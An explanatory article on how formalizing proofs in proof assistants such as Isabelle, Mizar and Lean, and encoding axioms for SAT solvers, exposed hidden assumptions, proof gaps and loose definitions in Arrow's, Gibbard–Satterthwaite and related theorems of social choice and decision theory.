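# Hidden assumptions and errors exposed by formalizing economic and decision-theoretic proofs

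## Machine-checked proofs and the kinds of fault they find

A proof assistant is a computer program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and definitions. The best-known ones are Isabelle, Mizar, Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Formalizing a theorem means writing it, its definitions and its proof in such a program's language. Over the past twenty years computer scientists, and lately some economists, have formalized theorems about how people vote, bid and choose. Some of these theorems are also premises in arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

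Readers of an ordinary proof assume many conditions without noticing, such as that a set is nonempty or that a process ends. Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016) tell economists in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* that a computer "does not make hidden assumptions". Anyone formalizing a proof must write all these conditions down, and occasionally one turns out not to hold.

Formalizing a proof used to take years of labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Hales dates practical autoformalization, in which a language model writes the formal proof, to 2026.

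### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A formal file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. This Lean statement says that a nonempty finite set of numbers has a largest member:

```
theorem best_exists (A : Finset ℝ) (h : A.Nonempty) :
    ∃ x ∈ A, ∀ y ∈ A, y ≤ x
```

The first line introduces a finite set A of real numbers and an assumption, labeled h, that A has at least one member. The second line states the conclusion that some x in A is at least as large as every y in A. The definitions of `Finset` and `Nonempty` come from Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which by Hales's figures holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can use.

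The author then writes the proof, usually as a script of commands called tactics. Each tactic makes the program try something, such as splitting the claim into cases, simplifying an equation or searching for a lemma that fits. Tactics can be large programs with bugs, but the bugs do little harm because the kernel, a small component that contains the rules of the logic, tests each step the tactics produce against those rules. One typical rule allows the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B". If a step matches no rule, the kernel rejects the proof. According to the Rocq manual, users can therefore rely on complicated plugins without fear of bugs in them.

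Kernels follow two main designs. Rocq and Lean write out each proof in full as a data object, which a separate short program can recheck. This possibility of independent checking is called the de Bruijn criterion (Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). Isabelle and its relatives instead use the programming language to make "theorem" a protected data type. Only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof.

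Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A week-old copy of an independent checker also accepted it, because of a different bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) uses the episode to argue for smaller kernels that start from very few principles, with everything else derived outside the kernel.

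To trigger this bug, someone had to send a malformed definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught it. The bug is therefore unlikely to affect an honest author proving a theorem about voting, who is much more likely to get the theorem's statement wrong.

### What the computer cannot check

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) distinguished whether a file contains a derivation ("Is it a theorem?") from whether the formal statement means what its author claims ("What theorem is it?"). A machine can answer the first question. Pollack argued that no machine can answer the second, because it requires comparing a formal statement with one in ordinary language. A person has to read the statement, its assumptions and every definition behind it, but not the proof.

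A formal statement is a faithful translation if it means the same as the informal one. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a file can compile without being faithful. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Without "positive", the claim is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the two lines as a well-formed statement.

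Trying to prove the theorem would expose that slip, but slips in the other direction can stay hidden permanently. "Every largest prime number is even" has a valid formal proof because no largest prime exists, and a theorem with contradictory assumptions is provable for the same reason, since nothing satisfies them. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 19% of a leading language model's formal versions of graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals. Sometimes the formal theorem is a different one altogether. When OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematics papers in October 2026, Xena counted around 38 papers whose code did not state the main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Workflows that use language models therefore check the translation separately. In *EconCSLib* (Garg 2026), the model writes Lean, Lean checks the proof, and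 people and other models judge the translation.

Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in a formal language and its formal proof is valid, the published proof may remain unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a language model can produce a proof that Lean accepts but that differs from the published one. The theorem is then true, but the published proof may still have a gap, which a person or program can find only by following the printed text line by line.

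### An assumption that surfaces

Economic writing often uses phrases like "let x be the best option available". Such a phrase assumes that the set of options has a member at least as good as all the others. The assumption is easy to miss on paper, where the phrase seems only to name something, but a proof assistant requires a proof of it.

The Lean statement above is false without the assumption h, because A might be empty. It is also false if A can be infinite. For example, suppose the options are all amounts of money strictly between 0 and 1, and more is better. No option is best, because for any x in the set, (x + 1)/2 is also in the set and is larger than x.

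Someone formalizing a proof sees an open goal, such as "A is nonempty", that nothing in the file helps to prove. They cannot tell from this whether the goal is false or merely hard, so they have to think about the model. The condition may follow from something elsewhere in the paper. If it doesn't, they have to add it to the theorem as an assumption.

Even a carefully worded theorem can omit a condition it needs. "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" is a standard theorem of analysis (a compact set of real numbers is bounded and contains all its limit points). The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no maximum, so the faithful Lean version in *The Faithfulness Gap* adds the condition that the set be nonempty. Few analysts would call the textbook sentence an error, since they read the condition into it.

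### Preferences and utility

A preference relation on a set of options specifies, for any options x and y, whether a person finds x at least as good as y, written x ≿ y. The person strictly prefers x to y if x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not. The two options tie if x ≿ y and y ≿ x both hold.

Preferences are complete if x ≿ y or y ≿ x for every pair of options x and y, so any two options are either ranked or tied. They are transitive if x ≿ y and y ≿ z imply x ≿ z.

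A utility function gives each option a number u(x) such that x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Since any two numbers are comparable and ≥ is transitive, only complete and transitive preferences can have a utility function. These two conditions are also enough for a finite set of options, though infinite sets can need further conditions. In the finite case, u(x) can be the number of options that x is at least as good as.

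Many theorems concern rules, such as voting rules and auctions, that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

### Six kinds of finding

One toy theorem can illustrate the kinds of fault a proof may have: "A person with complete and transitive preferences has a best option in every set of options."

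This is a *false statement*, a theorem that has a counterexample as printed. The set of numbers between 0 and 1 is a counterexample. But the author may have had only finite, nonempty sets in mind without saying so. The text then has a *hidden assumption*, a condition that a result or its proof needs but the text does not state. Both labels can apply to the same sentence, because the first describes what is printed and the second explains why it is wrong and how to fix it. A hidden assumption doesn't always make a theorem false, since sometimes only the given proof needs the condition and another proof works without it.

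The theorem is true if the set of options is required to be finite and nonempty, but its proof could still have a *proof gap*, a missing or invalid step in the published proof of a true statement. For example, the proof might start with any option, keep moving to a strictly better one until there is none, and rely only on finiteness to show that this process stops. Finiteness alone does not rule out a cycle from a to b to c and back to a. The proof has a gap because it never mentions transitivity, which does rule out such cycles.

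If the theorem also required that no two options tie, this condition would be a *superfluous assumption*, a stated condition that the result does not need. With ties there may be several best options, but there is still at least one.

The word "best" could itself be a *loose definition*, one that leaves some case undecided or doesn't match what its author meant. It might mean "at least as good as every option" or "no option is strictly better". The two meanings coincide when preferences are complete. If some options are incomparable, a set can have several members to which no other is strictly preferred, but none that is at least as good as all the rest.

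Finally, someone might cite the corrected theorem to show that an investor who can choose any amount strictly between 0 and 1 has an optimal choice. This is a *misapplied theorem*, a sound theorem cited without a condition that the conclusion needs.

These faults differ greatly in how much damage they do. A false statement withdraws support from every later result that used it in full generality. The harm from a hidden assumption depends on whether the cases to which people applied the theorem satisfy it, and a loose definition matters if a case it leaves undecided arises. A theorem whose proof had a gap is still true, although nobody could be sure of that until the gap was closed. Finding a superfluous assumption is a gain, because the theorem covers more than its author claimed. A misapplied theorem can do a lot of harm even when the theorem and its proof are correct, and detecting the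 mistake requires formalizing the argument that cites the theorem as well as the theorem itself.

A count of "problems found" therefore means almost nothing by itself. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project on a theorem from quantum complexity theory, in which AI agents and reviewers filed 25 notes on suspected gaps between the paper and its formal version. Nine notes led to no changes, thirteen to repairs in the formalization, and three to corrections of formal theorem statements. Only two of the 25 led to tighter or additional conditions in the paper's main theorem.

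Such a count should exclude the translator's own mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of formal statements of open problems, separates these from conventions that a source leaves implicit and from real errors in the source. Pure mathematics gives some idea of the usual proportions. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team spent ten months translating theorem statements from that leading journal by hand. A few printed statements had a problem, typically a missing implicit hypothesis, and the papers' authors confirmed that adding it changed neither the intended meaning nor the correctness of the result. The team translated only statements, so the exercise could not uncover gaps in the proofs. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which describes a tool for authors to check their own papers, holds that most such gaps leave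 the main conclusions intact.

### Why economic theory is exposed, and easy to check

In *The ForMaRE Project*, Lange, Rowat and Kerber (2013) set out a programme for bringing proof assistants into economics. They wrote that it is easy in the field, even for Nobel laureates, to assume a false theorem or overlook a case. One reason is that the proofs are often short and written in prose. Kerber and colleagues started from a one-paragraph proof in the auction literature that simply asserts that only one circumstance matters and deals with the opposite case "by symmetric argument". They had to spell the proof out on paper before they could formalize it.

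Economists also use many versions of each theorem. Textbooks differ on whether they allow ties and on whether the options are finite in number or form a continuum. An author who takes the definition from one book and the proof from another may end up with a combination that nobody has proved. The conditions that would reveal the mismatch are often stated only at the start of a chapter, or left out because everyone in the field takes them for granted. The same problem occurs in logic textbooks. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that missed assumptions because the book had introduced them far from where it used them.

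These findings do not show that faulty theorems are common in economics. Kerber and colleagues were unsure whether the field had ever had a disastrous mistaken proof, and suspected that poor models and errors in data or code had done more harm.

The statements of these theorems are easy to formalize. Many need little more than a finite set of people, a set of options, a ranking for each person and a rule that turns rankings into an outcome. A theorem about voting may need a page, whereas a Lean version of the statement alone of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rested on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib in November 2026, according to Xena. Anyone checking whether that statement is faithful has to understand those lines. The proofs are manageable too, because the informal proofs are short and a formal proof is typically about four times the size of its informal source,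 by a measure that Kerber and colleagues cite. Models with continuous prices or infinitely many states of the world take more work because they bring in analysis and probability theory, which also make it easier to omit a condition.

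## Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: missing cases in textbook proofs

Social choice theory studies rules that combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its two most famous theorems show that only a dictatorship can satisfy a few modest-looking requirements. Kenneth Arrow published his theorem in 1950, and Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved theirs in the 1970s. Many textbooks include short proofs of both theorems, and by 2007 three people had each formalized at least one of them. Formalization confirmed the theorems but showed that some of the printed proofs were missing cases.

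### What the theorems state

Suppose some voters each rank the same alternatives, which might be candidates or policies. A *profile* records every voter's ranking. A *social welfare function* turns every possible profile into one ranking for the whole group, which must be complete and transitive like the voters' own. Arrow's theorem imposes two conditions on it:

- *Unanimity*: if every voter ranks x below y, the group ranks x below y.
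- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. Where the voters put other alternatives makes no difference.

If there are finitely many voters and at least three alternatives, any social welfare function that meets both conditions has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the group always shares.

With only two alternatives, majority voting meets both conditions and has no dictator, but with three it can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose Ann ranks tea below coffee below juice, Bob ranks coffee below juice below tea, and Carol ranks juice below tea below coffee. Two of the three rank tea below coffee, two rank coffee below juice, and two rank juice below tea, so the majorities form a cycle. Declaring all three drinks tied when this happens violates independence. If Carol moves tea to the top of her ranking,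 the cycle disappears and the group ranks coffee below juice, even though no voter has changed their mind about those two drinks.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns *social choice functions*, which pick a single winner from each profile of voters' rankings, here without ties. If there are finitely many voters and at least three alternatives, each of which wins in some profile, then a strategyproof social choice function always picks the same voter's favourite.

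### Objections from human readers

People found errors in this literature long before they used computers to check its proofs. According to *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem* (Cato, 2013), Julian Blau showed in 1957 that Arrow's theorem was false as originally stated, and the mistake also affected a proof that Inada had published in 1954. Arrow corrected the statement in 1963.

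Arrow's definition of independence was loose as well. He required independence for "a given environment", meaning a set of available alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* explains that this could mean every environment or only some particular one. For the theorem, independence must hold for every environment, including each pair of alternatives.

In 1979 the logician Richard Routley made a much broader charge, that the standard and textbook proofs of Arrow's theorem were, "like the original proofs, invalid". Hardly anyone took this up. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (higher-order logic, which Isabelle implements), published in 2009, Nipkow reported that Google Scholar listed three citations of Routley's paper, one in German and two in Serbian, and more than 5,000 of Arrow's book.

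Wiedijk (2009), in *Formalizing Arrow's theorem*, suggested that Routley's own proof might be the first fully correct one. The early formalizations don't show whether Routley was right about the older proofs, because none of them started from Arrow's text. The closest is an Isabelle file that Peter Gammie finished in 2006, based on proofs from Amartya Sen's 1970 book. Gammie (2026), in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*, the current release of that file, describes the work as tedious but reports no mistakes in the proofs. For example, where Sen's argument needs a voter who prefers x to y to z, the formal proof has to give every voter a complete ranking of all the alternatives, including those the argument doesn't use, and show that each ranking is transitive. Sen's proof predates Routley's paper and seems to have needed only this kind of added detail.

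### A tie in Geanakoplos's first proof

Nipkow, one of Isabelle's developers, took his proofs from *Three Brief Proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* by the economist John Geanakoplos. It appeared as a technical report in 2001 and as a journal article in 2005, and each proof fills roughly a page. Nipkow formalized the first of them in the summer of 2002. It allows ties and has four steps:

1. Suppose every voter puts some alternative b at the very top or the very bottom of their ranking. Then the group also puts b at the very top or the very bottom.
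2. Start with b at the bottom for everyone and let the voters move it to the top one at a time. By step 1, the group must at some point move b from the bottom straight to the top. The voter who triggers this is pivotal for b.
3. The pivotal voter for b dictates the group's ranking of every pair that does not include b.
4. The same voter is pivotal for every alternative, and is therefore a dictator.

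Geanakoplos proved step 1 by contradiction. If the group puts b somewhere in between, then there are alternatives a and c such that the group ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. Now suppose every voter moves c above a. Since b is at one end of every ranking, the voters can do this without moving a or c past b. By independence the group still ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, so by transitivity it ranks a at least as high as c. But by unanimity it ranks c above a.

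The instruction to move c above a makes no sense if a and c are the same alternative, and the argument does not rule this out. Suppose the group has tea and coffee tied at the top and juice at the bottom, and let b be coffee. Tea is at least as high as coffee, and coffee is at least as high as tea, so tea could serve as both a and c. Bringing in another alternative d fixes this. If the group ranks d at least as high as b, d can replace a. If not, d can replace c. Nipkow needed about 20 lines of Isabelle for this repair.

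Wiedijk independently formalized the same proof in Mizar and ran into the same problem, which he had not noticed when he read the proof on paper. Neither man called it an error. Wiedijk wrote that he had found no real errors, only omissions of trivial cases, but allowed that one might call the printed proof incomplete here. It is a proof gap, but a very small one.

Mizar has a tool that flags any assumption a step cites but does not need. Wiedijk used it to find the three places where the proof relies on there being at least three alternatives. The first is the choice of d above. The second is in step 2, where two alternatives would be enough and a more careful argument could probably avoid the assumption. The third is in step 4, which compares the pivotal voters for b and c by looking at some other alternative.

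### The missing case in the third proof

Geanakoplos's third proof looked the shortest, and Nipkow tried it first, but in 2002 he could not formalize it in Isabelle. It depends on a lemma called *pairwise neutrality*, which means in effect that the names of the alternatives don't matter. Take two profiles without ties, and suppose the voters who rank a below b in the first are exactly those who rank a′ below b′ in the second. Then the group ranks a below b in the first if and only if it ranks a′ below b′ in the second.

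The usual argument supposes that the group ranks a below b in the first profile. Let every voter move a′ to just below a (unless a′ = a) and b′ to just above b (unless b′ = b). No voter's ranking of a against b changes, so by independence the group still ranks a below b. By unanimity it ranks a′ below a and b below b′, so by transitivity it ranks a′ below b′. Each voter now ranks a′ against b′ as in the second profile, so by independence the group ranks a′ below b′ there too.

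This argument fails when an alternative appears in both pairs but in different positions. In the first profile, let Ann rank tea below coffee and Bob rank coffee below tea. In the second, let Ann rank coffee below juice and Bob rank juice below coffee. Pairwise neutrality implies that the group ranks tea below coffee in the first profile if and only if it ranks coffee below juice in the second. Here a is tea, b and a′ are both coffee, and b′ is juice. The usual argument requires every voter to move coffee to just below tea. But Ann ranks tea below coffee, and the argument has to keep her ranking of that pair fixed. After the move, both voters rank coffee below tea, so the group's ranking of the pair need not match its ranking in the first profile.

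The 2001 report overlooked every case in which a = b′ or b = a′. Nipkow emailed Geanakoplos about this in July 2002, adding that the text was confusing because it never made clear that the lemma involved two profiles. The 2005 article mentions both profiles and adds the case where one pair is the exact reverse of the other (a = b′ and b = a′). Its condition for the usual argument is so complicated that Nipkow needed "a lot of head-scratching" and Isabelle's help to see that it just meant a ≠ b′ and b ≠ a′. The article therefore still omits the cases where only one of the two equalities holds, as in the tea, coffee and juice example.

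The computer scientist Noam Nisan followed the 2005 proof in his chapter of the 2007 textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory*. He began by assuming "without loss of generality" that a′ ≠ b, saying that one could rename the alternatives. Renaming cannot remove an exact reversal, where a′ = b and b′ = a, so Nipkow asked him about that case. Nisan replied that a reversal cannot happen, because each voter ranks a below b exactly when they rank a′ below b′. That would be right if both rankings came from the same profile, since nobody ranks tea below coffee exactly when they rank coffee below tea. But the lemma compares two profiles, and Ann can rank tea below coffee in the first and coffee below tea in the second. The rest of Nisan's proof also fails when b′ = a.

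| Pairs compared | Geanakoplos 2001 | Geanakoplos 2005 | Nisan 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea–coffee and tea–juice | covered | covered | covered |
| tea–coffee and coffee–juice | missing | missing | missing |
| tea–coffee and coffee–tea | missing | covered | missing |

Nipkow's repair builds the difficult cases out of the easy one. To get from tea–coffee to its reverse, he goes through tea–juice and coffee–juice:

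tea–coffee → tea–juice → coffee–juice → coffee–tea

Each arrow replaces just one drink and leaves the other in its position, so the usual argument covers it.

For tea–coffee and coffee–juice, he reverses every ranking in the first profile, so that Ann ranks coffee below tea and Bob ranks tea below coffee. By the reversal case, the group ranks tea below coffee in the first profile if and only if it ranks coffee below tea in the reversed one. The pairs coffee–tea and coffee–juice both begin with coffee, so the usual argument relates the reversed profile to the second profile. Combining these two results proves the missing case.

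The lemma depends on a third alternative in the reversal that Nisan dismissed. With only tea and coffee, a group could rank tea above coffee unless every voter preferred coffee. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence, but it favours tea, so it violates pairwise neutrality.

The proof also needs the case that both authors missed. After proving the lemma, Geanakoplos lets the voters switch one by one from ranking coffee below tea to ranking tea below coffee. Suppose the group switches when Ann does. To show that Ann is a dictator, he must also show that she prevails whenever she ranks coffee below tea. With three drinks, he puts juice between coffee and tea in her ranking and infers how the group ranks coffee and juice from how it ranked tea and coffee. This inference is the missing case. Other proofs establish the theorem, but the third proof as printed does not.

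### From Arrow's theorem to Gibbard–Satterthwaite

Nipkow then derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's, again following Nisan. The proof turns a strategyproof social choice function f into a social welfare function. To compare x and y, every voter moves both to the top of their ranking without changing the order between them, and the group ranks x below y if f then picks y. One can show that this social welfare function produces a proper ranking and satisfies Arrow's two conditions, so it has a dictator. The last step is to show that f always picks the dictator's favourite.

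Nisan's version has two omissions, each fixed by adding one condition. His definition of the group's ranking doesn't require x and y to be different. If they are the same, f picks x when everyone moves x to the top, so x is ranked below itself. He also uses the lemma that f picks a member of a set S whenever all voters put the members of S at the top. This is false if S is empty, so the lemma tacitly assumes that S is nonempty.

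The largest omission was in the last step, where Nisan wrote only "obvious". Nipkow could not see how to avoid an argument there. Let w be the winner that f picks, and let x be any other alternative. If every voter moves x and w to the top, keeping them in the same order, no voter has lowered w relative to any alternative. A property called monotonicity then guarantees that w still wins. So the group ranks x below w, and the dictator does too, since the group's ranking is the dictator's. Monotonicity follows from strategyproofness by induction, changing one voter's ranking at a time. Nisan had spelled out such inductions everywhere else.

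### Stating Arrow's theorem correctly

Wiedijk was surprised that it took him a while to find the right formal statement of Arrow's theorem. Ties were the main difficulty. He first read unanimity as "if every voter ranks x no higher than y, so does the group". But then the theorem is false, because a rule that always ranks all alternatives as tied satisfies both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives and has no dictator. Unanimity has to be stated in terms of strict preferences: if every voter ranks x strictly below y, so does the group.

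Independence is also easy to get slightly wrong. Nipkow's formalization of the first proof requires that if the same voters rank x strictly below y in two profiles, then the group ranks x strictly below y in both or in neither. This treats a voter who ties x and y like one who ranks y below x, whereas the usual condition distinguishes them.

The difference affects which rules the theorem covers. Consider a group that follows Ann's ranking but lets Bob break her ties. This rule satisfies unanimity and the usual independence condition. Suppose Bob ranks tea below coffee. If Ann ties the two drinks, the group ranks tea below coffee. If Ann ranks coffee below tea, so does the group. Bob is the only one who ranks tea strictly below coffee in both profiles, so Nipkow's formal condition requires the group to rank the drinks the same way in both, but this rule does not. His formal theorem therefore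 covers fewer rules than the theorem he states in English. Wiedijk also considered the shorter condition but used the usual one, so his Mizar proof covers the rules that Nipkow's leaves out. The problem does not arise in Nipkow's version of the third proof because it has no ties.

The same example shows that "dictator" must be defined carefully. Nipkow's English text defines a dictatorship as a function that always selects one fixed person's preference. Letting Bob break Ann's ties is not a dictatorship in this sense, because the group doesn't share Ann's ties, so Arrow's theorem is false under this definition when voters can have ties. Wiedijk noticed that Geanakoplos's proof establishes a weaker kind of dictator, whose strict preferences the group always shares but who cannot make the group indifferent.

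A proof assistant would have accepted any of these definitions. Wiedijk recalled a case from Isabelle in which someone had defined a prime as an integer with exactly two divisors. No ordinary prime meets that definition, because negative divisors also count; 7, for example, has the divisors 1, 7, −1 and −7. Several lemmas about primes nevertheless had valid formal proofs.

### Finitely many alternatives, finitely many voters

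Geanakoplos and many other writers unnecessarily assume that the set of alternatives is finite. Nipkow dropped this assumption in his formalization of the third proof, and noted that Routley had already seen that it was unnecessary. The proof compares only a few alternatives at a time, so the number of others does not matter.

The assumption does make the proofs more convenient. In his first formalization, Nipkow represented each ranking by a utility function and moved an alternative to the top by giving it the highest existing utility plus one, but an infinite set of utilities may have no highest member. His second needed at least one ranking of all the alternatives to start from, which is trivial to find for a finite set. For arbitrarily large sets he used the well-ordering theorem, a powerful result of set theory, which he suspected was overkill. Gammie had a different problem, because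 Isabelle's library defines the size of every infinite set as 0. Using that size to write "at least three alternatives" would have accidentally excluded infinite sets, so he defined his own way of counting.

Formal proofs can contain superfluous assumptions too. Gammie's theorem requires at least two voters, although with only one voter, unanimity alone makes that voter a dictator. May's theorem, a 1952 characterization of majority voting between two candidates, also had a superfluous condition. Decisiveness, one of its four conditions, required the rule to give exactly one result for every profile. *Formalizing May's Theorem* (Li, 2022) left it out of a Coq version because every mathematical function does this by definition. Other writers had already dropped it for the same reason.

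Arrow's theorem can fail when there are infinitely many voters, although Wiedijk wrote that one can drop the finiteness condition on voters, alternatives or both. His formal theorem is unaffected, since it assumes that both sets are finite. The mistake is in the prose around it, which Mizar did not check.

Peter Fishburn published a counterexample with infinitely many voters in 1970. Julian Blau apparently knew of the result in 1960 but never published his proof, according to Eastaugh, in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*. The clearest explanation of it comes from Kirman and Sondermann. Call a coalition of voters *decisive* if, for any x and y, the group ranks x below y whenever all the coalition's members do. Kirman and Sondermann showed that under Arrow's two conditions, with at least three alternatives, the decisive coalitions form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter:

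- The coalition of all voters is decisive, and the empty coalition is not.
- A decisive coalition stays decisive if more voters join it.
- If two coalitions are decisive, so is the coalition of voters who belong to both.
- For any coalition, either it or the coalition of everybody else is decisive.

Therefore, if we split a decisive coalition in two, one of the parts is decisive. With finitely many voters, repeated splitting eventually leaves a decisive coalition with a single member, who is a dictator. Sen's proof, in Gammie's version, uses finiteness similarly. It takes a smallest coalition that is decisive in a slightly weaker sense and shows that it can have only one member.

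With infinitely many voters, the splitting may never end. Suppose the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on and, for simplicity, that no voter ranks two alternatives equally. Choose an ultrafilter that contains every coalition missing only finitely many voters. Let the group rank x below y exactly when the voters who do so form a coalition in the ultrafilter.

- *The group has a ranking.* For any x and y, either the voters who rank x below y or those who rank y below x form a decisive coalition. If one decisive coalition ranks x below y and another ranks y below z, then the voters in both rank x below z, and they are decisive too. Majority voting lacks this property, because two majorities may have only a minority in common.
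- *Arrow's conditions hold.* Unanimity holds because the coalition of all voters is decisive. Independence holds because the rule looks only at how voters rank x against y.
- *Nobody is a dictator.* If voter 5 ranks tea below coffee and everyone else disagrees, only one voter is missing from the opposing coalition. It is therefore decisive, and voter 5 loses.

Nobody could use this rule in practice, because specifying the ultrafilter means choosing whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered voters are decisive, and making infinitely many similar choices consistently. Eastaugh explains that ordinary set theory without the axiom of choice cannot prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, and that Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the statement that they exist on every infinite set. For certain countable families of voters, coalitions and profiles, much weaker axioms are enough, about as strong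 as those needed for standard theorems of analysis. Arrow's theorem itself needs only a very weak system of arithmetic.

The rule isn't very democratic either. If the voters form a continuum, one can keep halving a decisive coalition until its share of the population is as small as one likes. *Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) similarly shows, in a different framework, that arbitrarily small groups impose their wishes on society. *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras* (Mihara, 1997) proves that in an infinite society Arrow's two conditions conflict with treating all individuals equally if the rule must handle a modestly rich set of profiles.

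Real electorates are finite, so Arrow's theorem applies to them. But economists often use models with infinitely many people, and philosophers discuss infinite populations. Arrow's theorem does not imply that an endless series of generations must have a dictator. Gammie mentions that Routley relaxed the assumption of finitely many voters with "some fancier set theory". Any such extension must also change something else in the theorem, because Fishburn's counterexample shows that the theorem is false if only that assumption is dropped.

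### The length of the formal proofs and their value

Nipkow's formalization of the first proof takes 350 lines of Isabelle, or about six pages, plus some 100 lines of auxiliary lemmas. The original takes about a page and a half. The third proof takes 300 lines, including the missing cases. His derivation of Gibbard–Satterthwaite is only 20% shorter than his proofs of Arrow's theorem, even though it starts from Arrow's theorem. This made him question the common view that each theorem follows easily from the other.

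Wiedijk's Mizar file has 1,121 lines, of which about 440 state and prove the main theorem. The work took him about a week, including a two-day false start. He had expected this from the rule of thumb that a textbook page takes one week to formalize.

Nipkow found social choice theory "perfectly suitable" for proof assistants and wanted people to translate it systematically, but he doubted that this would lead to new insights into either social choice or theorem proving. His results for Arrow's theorem support this doubt. He repaired every gap with ideas already in the proofs, and Routley had found the superfluous assumption thirty years earlier.

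The study is more informative about how well people check short proofs. Geanakoplos knew that his case distinction was incomplete and revised it, but the published version was still incomplete. Nisan then wrote a shorter version for a textbook, left out a case that Geanakoplos had added, and defended the omission when asked. Both were specialists, the proof was one page long, and they knew the theorem was true, which may be why nobody looked harder. Computers have also helped people discover new impossibility theorems in social choice. Those discoveries came from searches with SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a list of yes-or-no constraints can all hold at once, rather than from checking old proofs.

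## Voting and choice axioms tested by SAT solvers

Nipkow and Wiedijk formalized existing proofs, whereas a SAT solver needs only the axioms. Researchers write the axioms as yes-or-no constraints for a small number of options, and the solver either finds a rule that satisfies them all or reports that none exists. This method can show that a published theorem is false, but it cannot find gaps in a published proof, because the solver does not use the proof. The best example of a false theorem is one from 2000 about choosing without knowing the odds, although an economist had already found the mistake by hand.

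### Ranking sets of possible outcomes

Imagine sealed boxes that each contain one coin. A buyer prefers gold to silver, silver to bronze and bronze to tin. The label on each box lists the coins that might be inside, but the buyer knows nothing about the odds. Is a box marked "silver" better than one marked "gold or bronze"? The ranking of the coins does not settle this. Economists call the problem choice under complete uncertainty, and they propose axioms for turning a ranking of single options into a ranking of sets. Two of these axioms are:

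- *Dominance*: adding a coin to the label makes the box strictly better if the coin is better than every coin already listed, and strictly worse if it is worse than all of them.
- *Independence*: if one box is strictly better than another, adding the same new coin to both labels does not reverse the order, though it may produce a tie.

In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that with six or more options, no complete and transitive ranking of the sets satisfies both dominance and independence. Their theorem needs completeness. Suppose the buyer ranks one box at least as high as another exactly when its best coin and its worst coin are both at least as good. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) points out that this ranking satisfies both axioms. The theorem does not rule it out because it leaves some boxes incomparable, such as "silver" and "gold or bronze".

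### From axioms to constraints

Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin showed in 2009 how a SAT solver could help prove Arrow's theorem. They proved by hand that the whole theorem follows from the case of two voters and three alternatives, then gave that case to the solver. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss 2014, first published in a journal in 2011) adapted the method to rankings of sets.

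With four coins there are 15 possible labels. For each ordered pair of labels A and B, the program creates a variable w(A, B), which is true if A is at least as good as B. That makes 225 variables, and another 16 describe the ranking of the coins themselves. The program then turns each axiom into clauses. A clause is a list of claims of which at least one must be true. For independence, it writes one clause for each choice of A, B and a coin x that neither label mentions:

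¬w(A, B) ∨ w(B, A) ∨ w(A ∪ {x}, B ∪ {x})

In words, either A is not at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or A with x added is at least as good as B with x added. The first two are both false exactly when A is strictly better than B, so the third must then be true.

The solver tries to make every clause true by setting each variable to true or false. If it succeeds, the assignment describes a ranking that anyone can check against the axioms. If it reports that no such assignment exists, the axioms conflict for that number of options.

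Checking every ranking is infeasible because the six options in Kannai and Peleg's theorem form 63 nonempty sets, which can be ranked in about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways when ties are allowed. The SAT solver zChaff took about five seconds to show that the constraints, which need only 4,005 variables, are contradictory.

That covers exactly six options, but the theorem covers six or more. If some ranking satisfied the axioms for ten options, removing four options and every set containing any of them would leave a ranking for six. That ranking would still satisfy the axioms, because a statement about all sets remains true when some sets are removed. No such ranking exists for six options, so none exists for ten.

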